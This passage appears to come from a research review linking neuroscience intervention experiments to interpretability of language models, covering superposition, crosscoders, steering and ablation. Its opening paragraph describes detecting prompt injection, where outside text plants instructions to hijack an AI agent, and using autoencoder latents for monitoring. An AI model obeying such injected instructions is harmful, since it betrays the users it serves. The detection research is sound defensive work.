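In another experiment, Luo and colleagues tried to detect prompt injection, in which text from an outside source contains instructions meant to hijack an AI agent. They trained a classifier at the end of the suspicious text and applied it up to 350 tokens later. Slow latents preserved the signal better than fast latents or standard autoencoders did. However, the state equation itself acts as memory, so with λ = 0.999, 70 per cent of an earlier contribution remains after 350 tokens even if the language model has lost the information. The result shows that the autoencoder could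 be useful for monitoring, but the measurements on standard autoencoders are better evidence that the language model itself carries information forward.

These studies give a reason to question dictionaries that ignore order, although the studies mostly look for one latent that stays active. A search over lags could find different latents that regularly follow one another. Russo and Durstewitz's correction, which subtracts the opposite lag, might help here too. Two latents for chemistry terms will often occur near each other in a chemistry text, but if they do so equally in both orders, the subtraction would remove the effect of the shared topic.

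### One feature at several ages

Recurrent neural networks (RNNs) have to store what they remember of past inputs in a single list of numbers, called the hidden state. *Geometry of naturalistic object representations in recurrent neural network models* (2024) describes networks that separate objects seen at different times into "chronological memory subspaces". *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs under Memory Demands* (Sharma, Proca and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the hidden state has too few dimensions to keep such memories apart.

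Their networks had to output each input after a delay of k steps. In the simplest version, the hidden state is

h(t) = W_x x(t) + W_h h(t − 1)

An input that arrived s steps ago has passed through W_h s times, so its direction is now W_hˢW_x. The same feature therefore has a different direction at each age. A network that keeps d features for k steps must represent d(k + 1) combinations of feature and age. If there are more combinations than dimensions, their directions must overlap. Sharma and colleagues call this *temporal superposition*.

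For example, suppose a two-dimensional network has to repeat one number after three steps. Each step rotates the stored number by 90 degrees and shrinks it to 70 per cent of its length. A new input points at 0 degrees, and after three steps it points at 270 degrees, where the network reads it out. Inputs zero or two steps old are at right angles to the reading direction, so they don't affect the output. An input one step old points the opposite way, so a ReLU on the output removes it. The network can hold inputs of four different ages in two dimensions, and each gives the right output if it is the only one present.

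This arrangement has two weaknesses. An input that is seven steps old has turned full circle and points along the reading direction again, at 24 per cent of the strength of the correct input. Sharma and colleagues call this *projection interference*. Inputs can also combine misleadingly, which they call *composition interference*. If equal inputs arrived one and three steps ago, the newer one is stronger and points the opposite way, so it cancels the older one and the output is zero. Composition interference requires two inputs to be present at once, so it matters much less when inputs are rare.

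The trained networks behaved accordingly. When inputs were frequent, the directions for the relevant ages spread over about 90 degrees, and old inputs gradually faded. When inputs were rare, the directions spread over about 270 degrees and used the half of the space where the output ReLU gives zero. Networks that also had a ReLU between time steps could remove an input abruptly once it was no longer needed.

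Longer delays also reduced the number of features a network could keep. With two dimensions and five features of different importance, the networks kept five features with no delay, three with a delay of one step, two with a delay of two and one with longer delays. They either kept a feature for the whole delay or dropped it, because remembering it for part of the delay doesn't help with this task.

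These patterns come from selected small networks. Shi and colleagues report that only about 8 to 54 per cent of the trained networks showed them, depending on the experiment. Sharma and colleagues also assumed that inputs at different times were independent, which is untrue of language, but they found similar behaviour in the best networks with 100 dimensions and 75 features. With a delay of two steps, those networks would have needed to represent 225 combinations to keep everything.

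The comparison with brains is fairly natural because cortical circuits are recurrent and short-term memory is limited. It also applies to language models that use recurrence instead of attention. A transformer has less need to store the past this way because it can look up earlier tokens. But its residual stream may still have to represent both "this word is French" and "the previous word was French", and a researcher who expects one direction per property could mistake these for unrelated features.

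### Features during training and fine-tuning

Following a feature through training is hard because separately trained dictionaries differ even when the language model stays the same. Comparing one dictionary per checkpoint would therefore exaggerate the change. A *crosscoder* reduces this problem by sharing one list of latents across several checkpoints and giving each latent a separate writing direction at each checkpoint. Xuyang Ge and colleagues used crosscoders on language models in 2025 and found that most features began to form around a particular point in training, while more complex ones tended to appear later.

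This is closer to development than to drift, because the model's abilities are also changing. Fine-tuning a finished model on new material is a better comparison for drift if its performance on old tasks stays the same. But fine-tuning often makes a model lose old abilities, which is known as catastrophic forgetting.

Superposition gives one explanation for such losses. Suppose fine-tuning adds the direction of feature A to a later neuron's input weights. If the directions of features A and B have length one and a cosine of 0.3, the neuron's response to A rises by 1 and its response to B rises by 0.3, even if B never occurred in the fine-tuning data. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) develops an account of this kind, in which features compete for limited capacity.

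*Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (2026) tracks known features through a series of tasks in toy models. The features reorganised when the task changed and then settled, and the networks forgot weak, heavily overlapping features the most. This may not hold for large language models, whose true features are unknown.

Fine-tuning also differs from drift in how the readers adapt. Backpropagation adjusts the weights that write a feature and the later weights that read it together, to reduce the same error. A probe or sparse autoencoder trained on the old version gets no such adjustment, so it may fail as the classifier that learned odours on the first day did a month later.

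Researchers can check for this by running the same texts through both versions of the model. If the old probe fails on the new version but a newly trained probe succeeds, the information is still there in a different form. If both fail, the model may have lost the information, or may now represent it in a way this kind of probe can't read.

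## Intervention experiments on assemblies and features

To find out whether the rest of a network uses an assembly or a feature, researchers have to change the assembly or feature and measure what else changes. In a brain, the most precise method is holographic optogenetics. Neuroscientists give neurons one protein that makes them fire in response to light and another that glows when they are active. They shape a laser beam to hit chosen cells in an awake animal, and record those cells and their neighbours through a microscope.

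### Recreating an illusory edge without an image

In one visual illusion, three black discs with wedges cut out make people see a white triangle, including edges that cross blank parts of the picture. Mice that have learned to tell real edges apart can also tell illusory ones apart. In *Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference*, Shin, Ogando and colleagues (2025) identified neurons in the mouse primary visual cortex (V1) that respond to an illusory edge, then activated them with no image present.

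Shin and colleagues had to exclude neurons that respond only to part of a picture. Two of their images contained an illusory diagonal bar. Exchanging the lower halves of these images gave two control images with the same parts but no bar. A neuron that responds to one part should respond to one image with a bar and one without. About 4.3 per cent of neurons in the upper layers of V1 responded to one of the bar images and to neither control. A decoder trained on the four images usually classified a picture of a real bar as the matching illusory one. It stopped doing so when they removed these illusory-edge cells from its input.

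In 24 sessions with four mice, the experimenters stimulated an average of 18 illusory-edge cells at once, with ten pulses of light over a second. They then ran the decoder on the resulting activity of neurons more than 50 micrometres from every target. It chose the matching image in about 40 per cent of trials, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance and 48 per cent on held-out trials with real images. The experimenters had stimulated nearly every illusory-edge cell in view, so the activity the decoder used came from other kinds of cells.

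Stimulating a similar number of cells that respond to single parts of the images did not have this effect, even though those cells carry enough information to tell the images apart. For a stricter comparison, Shin and colleagues used cells that respond to one control image and to neither bar image. They matched groups of these cells to the illusory-edge cells in number and selectivity, and found that stimulating them was much less effective at recreating the pattern for their own control image. This is the study's best evidence for pattern completion, because it suggests that the local network fills in some patterns more readily than others.

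The match to real visual activity was only partial. The decoder had to assign the activity to one of four images, even if it resembled none of them. The unstimulated neurons also became less active on average, after a brief rise in activity among those that respond to the bar images. The experiment did not test whether the mice saw an edge.

Shin and colleagues also report that the cells for single parts, but not the illusory-edge cells, recreated the matching pattern in higher visual areas. This contrast is weak, because the median accuracies were almost the same (27.8 and 27.5 per cent), but only the first result, from 22 groups of cells, was statistically significant. The second came from 11 groups. *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope* (Abdeladim, Jagadisan and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that specific signals travel between areas. The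 researchers stimulated groups of 3 to 20 cells in one visual area and identified the group from activity in other areas with 65 per cent accuracy, where chance is 50. They trained their decoder on stimulated trials, however, so the result shows that different groups have different effects elsewhere, but not that these effects resemble responses to images.

### Opposite effects from small and large groups

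In *Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations*, Ogando, Abdeladim and colleagues (2025) tested how the size of a stimulated group of V1 neurons affects neighbouring neurons. They found each neuron's preferred orientation, then stimulated groups of 1 to 100 neurons with the same preference while the mice looked at a grey screen. They tested more than 1,000 groups across 15 mice.

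As in the illusory-edge experiment, a decoder was trained on responses to real images and then classified the activity of unstimulated cells. Stimulating one or two cells made the decoder less likely to detect the stimulated cells' preferred orientation, while stimulating 10 to 100 made it more likely. The results varied a good deal from group to group, but the average effect clearly changed direction.

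The average activity of the surrounding excitatory cells fell for groups of every size. Large groups mainly suppressed cells that preferred the perpendicular orientation, which left cells with the shared preference relatively more active. Small groups had no such effect on the averages, but they shifted the pattern of activity in ways that only the decoder's weighting of individual cells revealed.

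Ogando and colleagues traced part of the suppression to inhibitory SST cells. Stimulated excitatory cells activated SST cells, especially those with the same orientation preference. When the researchers stimulated about ten SST cells, they mostly suppressed excitatory cells that shared their preference. Excitatory cells with the same preference therefore influence each other in two opposing ways, by direct excitation and by inhibition through SST cells. In a simulation, inhibition was stronger when one or two cells were active, and excitation was stronger when 25 were. But the researchers had searched for connection strengths that would produce this reversal, so the simulation shows only that the explanation could work.

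Inhibition between similar cells also improved decoding. When the mice saw striped patterns, stimulating SST cells that preferred the pattern's orientation reduced the decoder's error by about 27 per cent, while stimulating SST cells with a different preference did not reduce it. The matching cells reduced the evidence for orientations 45 degrees away, which are the most likely mistakes. In sparse coding, a pattern that accounts for the input should likewise reduce the weight of similar patterns. This experiment is some of the most direct evidence that cortical circuits do something similar, and that this can make decoding with a simple weighted sum more accurate.

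Other experiments suggest that the number of cells isn't the only thing that matters. In 2019, Selmaan Chettih and Christopher Harvey stimulated single V1 cells and found that this suppressed similar cells most. *The logic of recurrent circuits in the primary visual cortex* (2024) reports that stimulating small groups of cells produced much less of this effect. It notes that the single-cell experiment took place while the mice were viewing images, and left out more of the nearest neighbours. Either difference could hide or reveal an effect. The spacing between the stimulated cells also mattered in the 2024 study, and this factor doesn't exist when only one cell is stimulated.

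Kang, Babola and Kanold (2025), in *Rapid rebalancing of co-tuned ensemble activity in the auditory cortex*, stimulated five cells that preferred the same tone while playing that tone. Other cells with the same preference then responded less to it, but not to a different tone. Some decline is normal when a sound repeats, so the researchers compared these sessions with ones in which they set the laser's power to zero. The extra decline persisted in the next recording, after the stimulation had stopped. Five similar cells therefore competed with their neighbours in the presence of a sound, whereas in V1, without an image, groups only twice that size strengthened the shared orientation. The studies differ in both brain area and input, so they don't show which of these explains the different results.

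Theories of these networks give reasons to expect both outcomes. In the model described in *Learning excitatory-inhibitory neuronal assemblies in recurrent networks* (2021), inhibitory cells learn the same preferences as the excitatory cells they connect with, and similar neurons then compete. *Theory of neuronal perturbome in cortical networks* (Sadeh and Clopath, 2020) shows more generally how one neuron's influence on another depends on the pattern of connections. In a simulation of V1 in *Identifying properties of pattern completion neurons in a computational model* (2023), stimulating more excitatory cells steadily lowered the average firing rate of the excitatory cells, while that of the SST cells rose. A network can therefore complete a particular pattern while its average excitatory activity falls.

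### Widespread excitation from one cell

One recent experiment seems to contradict the finding that a single cell mostly suppresses its neighbours. Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2026), in *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex*, stimulated single V1 cells for a tenth of a second, 100 to 150 times each, in quiet mice that were not viewing an image. Within 132 milliseconds, about 15 per cent of the other recorded neurons became significantly more active, and fewer than 1 per cent became less active. A classifier could identify from the response which of up to ten cells the laser had hit, with about 60 per cent accuracy.

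The lack of suppression is less convincing than the increases in activity. Ribeiro and colleagues estimated spikes from the fluorescence signal, and most neurons fired so rarely that their expected count in 132 milliseconds was already close to zero and could hardly fall. The chosen threshold should also label about 2.5 per cent of unaffected neurons as less active by chance, but fewer than 1 per cent were labelled this way, which suggests that the test could barely detect decreases. The researchers acknowledge this difficulty. It doesn't explain the increases, which were about six times as common as chance would produce.

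Timing could account for some of the disagreement. Shin and colleagues averaged activity over a second and found that some neurons responded quickly while activity in others declined more slowly. A window of 132 milliseconds would capture more of the fast excitation and less of the slow suppression. The choice of cells may matter too, because Ribeiro and colleagues analysed only the 54 of 193 targets that responded reliably. Excluding the rest is reasonable, since a cell that doesn't fire can't influence other cells, but easily excited cells may also have unusually strong connections.

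The experiments also measured different things. Ribeiro and colleagues counted how many neurons changed, without sorting them by preferred orientation. A cell could make 15 per cent of its neighbours more active and still make its own preferred orientation harder to decode, if those neighbours mostly preferred other angles. The results still conflict on the average effect on the surrounding population, since Ogando and colleagues found suppression even for the smallest groups. Resolving this conflict would require stimulating the same cells and analysing the same recordings with both methods.

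Ribeiro and colleagues explain the spread by proposing that the cortex operates near a critical state, in which each spike leads on average to about one more. Activity then neither dies out at once nor grows without limit, so a small disturbance can travel far. Their simulation reproduced how the response grew with the number of spikes in the target cell. But it contained no inhibitory neurons, so it can't help explain why other groups saw so much inhibition.

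### Silencing the cells that two memories share

Simulated networks suggest that shared neurons can link two memories without merging them. Jun Yokose and colleagues tested this in mice in 2017. The mice learned to avoid a taste that had preceded illness, and to freeze at a tone that had preceded an electric shock. These memories were separate at first, but after the mice repeatedly recalled both together, the taste alone made the mice freeze, and the two memories shared more cells in the amygdala.

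The researchers then silenced the shared cells. The taste no longer made the mice freeze, but they still avoided it, and they still froze at the tone. The shared cells were therefore necessary for the link between the two memories but not for either memory alone.

Hebb's parallel routes could explain this. If each memory has 100 cells and they share 10, silencing those 10 leaves each with 90, which may be enough. But if the link between the memories runs only through the shared cells, silencing them removes it. An experimenter who tested only the two original memories would have concluded that these cells did nothing. Similarly, a test can miss a feature's effect if it doesn't include the behaviour that depends on that feature.

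Miry, Li and Chen (2021), in *The Quest for the Hippocampal Memory Engram*, point to experiments that erased one memory while sparing another that used some of the same cells. They conclude that a memory depends on particular synapses as well as on a set of easily excited cells, because erasing a memory that consisted only of those cells should damage every memory that shares them. Similarly, two features in a transformer can use the same neurons and still be separable through the weights that write and read them.

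The opposite experiment creates an overlap. When mice explore two places within a few hours and later receive a shock in one, they also freeze in the other. This doesn't normally happen when the visits are two days apart. In *Compartmentalized dendritic plasticity in the mouse retrosplenial cortex links contextual memories*, Sehgal, Almeida Filho and colleagues (2025) labelled the cortical cells that were active during the first visit and reactivated them on the day between the visits. The mice then linked the two places, but activating a random group of cells did not have this effect.

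Reactivating the cells might have worked by refreshing the first memory rather than by making the memories overlap. Sehgal and colleagues addressed this by making the same small set of cells more excitable before each visit, which also linked the places. They found that linked memories tended to use the same neurons and the same branches of those neurons, so a count of shared cells misses some of the structure. The memories still remained distinct.

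Other memory experiments come closer to showing pattern completion. Miry and colleagues describe studies in which silencing part of a memory's cells in the hippocampus only weakened recall, while activating part of them produced the full fear response, freezing. Both results would be expected if part of the pattern can recover the whole. But a mouse might freeze just as much when only some of the original activity has returned, so freezing alone does not show that the pattern is complete.

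### Steering and ablating features

To intervene on a feature in a language model, researchers can change the value of a latent. If h is a layer's activity, f is the latent's current value and w is its writing direction, they replace h with

h′ = h + (c − f)w

where c is any value they choose. Setting c to zero removes the latent, which is called ablation. Setting it unusually high or low is called steering. The rest of the activity stays the same at that layer, and later layers then process the altered version.

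The best-known examples are the 2024 experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. When the researchers set a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. A latent for errors in code was more informative because it worked in both directions. At three times its maximum, the model produced an error message for correct code. At minus five times its maximum, the model responded to code with a real bug by giving the output that correct code would have produced. When the researchers set a latent for functions that add numbers to five times its maximum, the model gave 3 as the output of a function that multiplied 1 by 2.

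The researchers identified these latents from the texts that activated them, then steered the model on texts where they were normally inactive, so the effects are separate evidence that the labels are sensible. But a few chosen examples don't show how often steering works, or whether it works better than simpler methods.

Later tests have been less favourable. In 2025, Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues released AxBench, which tests steering towards hundreds of concepts in two Gemma 2 models. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive. They also did worse at detecting a concept than one of the simplest directions to calculate, the difference between the average activity on texts with and without it.

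Some of the problem lies in how researchers choose latents. Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov showed in 2025 that the latents that best indicate a concept in the input are often not the ones that do most to produce it in the output. Choosing latents by their effect on the output made steering two to three times as effective, and competitive with methods that learn from labelled examples. This fits the distinction between reading and writing directions. A poor steering result can therefore come from a bad choice of latent as well as from a bad dictionary. But in the tests by Korznikov and colleagues, editing facts worked as well with latents that had stayed near random starting directions as with fully trained ones, so successful control is weak evidence that a latent is one of the model's own features.

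Ablation has produced one of the better results for latents. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. The classifier relied mostly on gender. When they ablated latents that a person had judged to be about gender, it became much better at identifying professions in balanced data and much worse at identifying gender. Ablating neurons instead helped less. The result is persuasive because general damage to the network would not improve one ability while impairing the other.

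An intervention can show that a component affects behaviour without showing what the component does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts song at once, but birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden loss probably disturbs other circuits that could work without that region. Language models also compensate for damage, within a single forward pass. After researchers ablate an attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer, later components often make up for part of the loss, though how much varies with the input. A small effect may therefore mean either that a component is unimportant or that other components compensated for its loss.

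### Double dissociation in subspaces

Neuroscientists have long used double dissociations to test whether two functions depend on separate machinery. For example, damage in one place might impair reading but not speech, while damage elsewhere impairs speech but not reading. The first result alone could simply mean that reading is harder, but the second rules out that explanation. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) ask whether artificial networks can show a double dissociation even when every neuron takes part in both functions.

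An example with two neurons shows how this is possible. Suppose task A uses the direction (0.71, 0.71) and task B uses (−0.71, 0.71). A signal of strength 1 for task A then makes both neurons fire at 0.71. Silencing the first neuron halves the reading for task A and creates a false reading of ½ for task B. A signal for task B would likewise be halved and create a false reading for task A, so removing either neuron damages both tasks. Removing all activity along task A's direction, however, eliminates task A's signal and leaves task B untouched.

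To search for such directions, Saha and colleagues multiply a layer's activity by a square matrix Q and divide the result into three blocks:

Qh = (z_A, z_B, z_rest)

One block should serve task A, another should serve task B, and the third should hold everything else. Q has more freedom at each stage. First, it may only reorder the neurons, which tests whether each task has its own neurons. Next, it may rotate the space, which allows any subspaces at right angles to each other. Finally, it may be any invertible linear map that keeps stretching within a limit, which also allows subspaces at other angles.

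They applied this to small recurrent networks that had learned 11 tasks based on animal experiments. They mainly compared two tasks that need quite different computations: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger. For each task, they trained Q and a simple readout so that one block contained enough information to perform it. They then set that block to zero at every time step, converted the activity back and measured accuracy on both tasks. Their double dissociation index is high when each ablation impairs its own task and spares the other.

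In networks with softplus neurons, whose activity is never negative, 74 per cent of neurons specialised in one of the two tasks. Ablating groups of neurons gave an index of 0.59, which rose to 0.73 after a rotation. In networks with tanh neurons, whose activity ranges from −1 to 1, 30 per cent of neurons specialised, and ablating neurons gave an index of 0.00. Rotation raised it to 0.37, and a general linear map raised it to 0.47. This difference fits Whittington and colleagues' finding that neurons specialise more when their activity can't be negative.

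| Ways of dividing the activity | Tanh network: double dissociation index | Vision model: advantage for content / style | Language model: advantage for syntax / meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons ranked by task | 0.00 | – | – |
| Best grouping of neurons | 0.08 | 1.0 / 1.1 | 0.33 / 0.16 |
| Rotation | 0.37 | 2.6 / 7.2 | 0.85 / 0.67 |
| General linear map | 0.47 | 5.3 / 16.1 | 0.94 / 0.66 |
| Kind of evidence | Ablation | Retrieval | Retrieval |

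The bottom row of the table matters because the paper's abstract says that "subspace ablation" separates content from style and syntax from semantics. The main experiments on vision and language models tested retrieval instead of ablating a subspace and measuring the model's performance. For the language models, Saha and colleagues trained one subspace to place paraphrases close together and another to do the same for sentences with the same grammatical template, then checked which sentences were nearest neighbours in each. A language score of 0.94 means that nearest neighbours were correct grammatical matches only 6 per cent as often in the meaning subspace as in the syntax subspace. The vision scores are ratios, so 1 means no advantage.

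The retrieval results show that a linear map can separate information about grammar from information about meaning. They don't show that the language model uses the subspaces separately, or at all. The researchers point out that paraphrases share many words, so vocabulary may explain some of the meaning subspace's performance. The syntax result is more striking, because sentences with the same template had few words in common. Saha and colleagues propose behavioural tests as a next step for the vision and language models. For a language model, that would mean removing the syntax subspace and checking whether grammatical judgements get worse while judgements of meaning remain intact, then doing the reverse.

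They also used the subspaces to predict brain scans. The style subspace better predicted activity in early visual areas, and the content subspace did better in higher ones. In the language areas, the meaning subspace predicted activity better than the syntax subspace, but the undivided representation did better than either. These results make the division look less arbitrary, though they are correlations and have the same limits as other encoding models.

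The causal evidence comes from the recurrent networks, and it has limits. The main test used a single pair of tasks, chosen because they share no computation, and related tasks might be harder to separate. An invertible linear map is also more flexible than a rotation, so it has more chances to produce a division that isn't in the network, though Saha and colleagues report controls that they think rule this out. In softplus networks, the more flexible map gave a slightly lower index than rotation did, 0.70 compared with 0.73. Every rotation is an invertible linear map, so the best possible index for invertible maps can't be lower than the best for rotations. The search must have missed the map with the best index, which can happen because it optimised each block for its task and not for the index.

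The experiment shows that two functions can be separated even when individual neurons contribute to both, provided that the researcher can intervene on directions. It does not test superposition. The blocks of Qh together have exactly as many dimensions as the layer, so the method looks for functions that occupy separate subspaces. Each block could still contain more features than dimensions.

Removing one direction in a brain while leaving another alone is difficult. A lesion removes cells, and the laser in these experiments can only add spikes. An experimenter would have to raise the activity of some neurons and lower that of others at the same moment, by amounts that depend on their current activity. The failure of brain scans to find separate areas for grammar and meaning is therefore compatible with separate subspaces, but neuroscientists can't yet test for those subspaces as directly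 as Saha and colleagues did.

### Dose, state and natural patterns

Superposition makes strong steering hard to interpret. Suppose no feature normally exceeds 1 and a researcher sets the Golden Gate Bridge feature to 10. A later neuron that reads along a direction with a cosine of 0.3 to the bridge direction receives 3 from it, three times the normal maximum for the neuron's own feature. Even a neuron that reads along an unrelated direction typically receives 0.16 in a layer of 4,096 dimensions. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the closest directions to the bridge latent were for other places in San Francisco, so steering strongly towards the bridge also steers strongly towards those places.

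Transformers also rescale their activity before most layers. If a researcher adds a vector three times as long as the original activity and at right angles to it, rescaling shrinks the original activity to about 32 per cent of its size. Odd behaviour under strong steering could therefore come from the added feature, from neighbouring features or from the weakening of the original activity.

Small pushes have the opposite problem, because a direction can matter a great deal and still seem to have no effect when the push is small. In 2024, Jett Janiak and colleagues gradually changed the activity in language models and measured the effect on the output. The output often barely changed until the activity reached a boundary, where it changed sharply. The stable regions between these boundaries became clearer during training and in larger models. Such regions are what one would expect if later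 layers use thresholds to remove interference, as some constructions for computing in superposition do.

In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added directions for particular concepts to the activity of Claude models and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. At the best strength and layer, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. Weaker injections usually went unnoticed, and stronger ones made the answers incoherent. Testing only one strength could have led to quite different conclusions depending on the strength chosen, just as testing only two cells, or only fifty, would have in V1.

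The effect of an intervention also depends on what the network is already doing. When the code-error latent was set to minus five times its maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet responded as if the bug were absent, but adding an empty Python prompt to the end of the text made it rewrite the code without the bug. In the auditory cortex, extra activity in five cells mainly affected how similar cells responded to their preferred tone. Averaging over many inputs would hide these differences, so it is more informative to report effects separately for inputs where the feature is active, absent, or competing with a similar feature.

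Finally, the network may respond differently to patterns that it never produces by itself. Experimenters can set a latent to ten times its maximum or make exactly 18 V1 cells fire together without the rest, but no natural text or image has these effects. Activation patching stays closer to natural activity by copying a value from one real input into another. The copied value is then realistic, but the combination may not be. Giorgi Giglemiani and colleagues found in 2024 that activity built from randomly chosen latents did not behave like a language model's real activity. It behaved much more like real activity when they matched the sparsity and the angles between latents, although the stable regions remained less pronounced. Later layers therefore seem to respond partly to which features occur together.

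For the same reason, steering doesn't yet count as pattern completion. When a steered model writes about fog and San Francisco, later layers may have recovered the features that normally accompany the bridge, or steering may have activated those features directly because their directions overlap with the one added. The text can also activate them, because once the model has written "bridge", that word becomes part of the input for the next token. A fair test would follow Shin and colleagues. Researchers would add a natural amount of one feature at a single token, stop steering, and keep the text that follows fixed. They would then exclude everything that overlap with the added direction can explain, and check whether a decoder trained on real texts about the bridge recognises what remains. As a control, they could add a group of equally strong features that never occur together.
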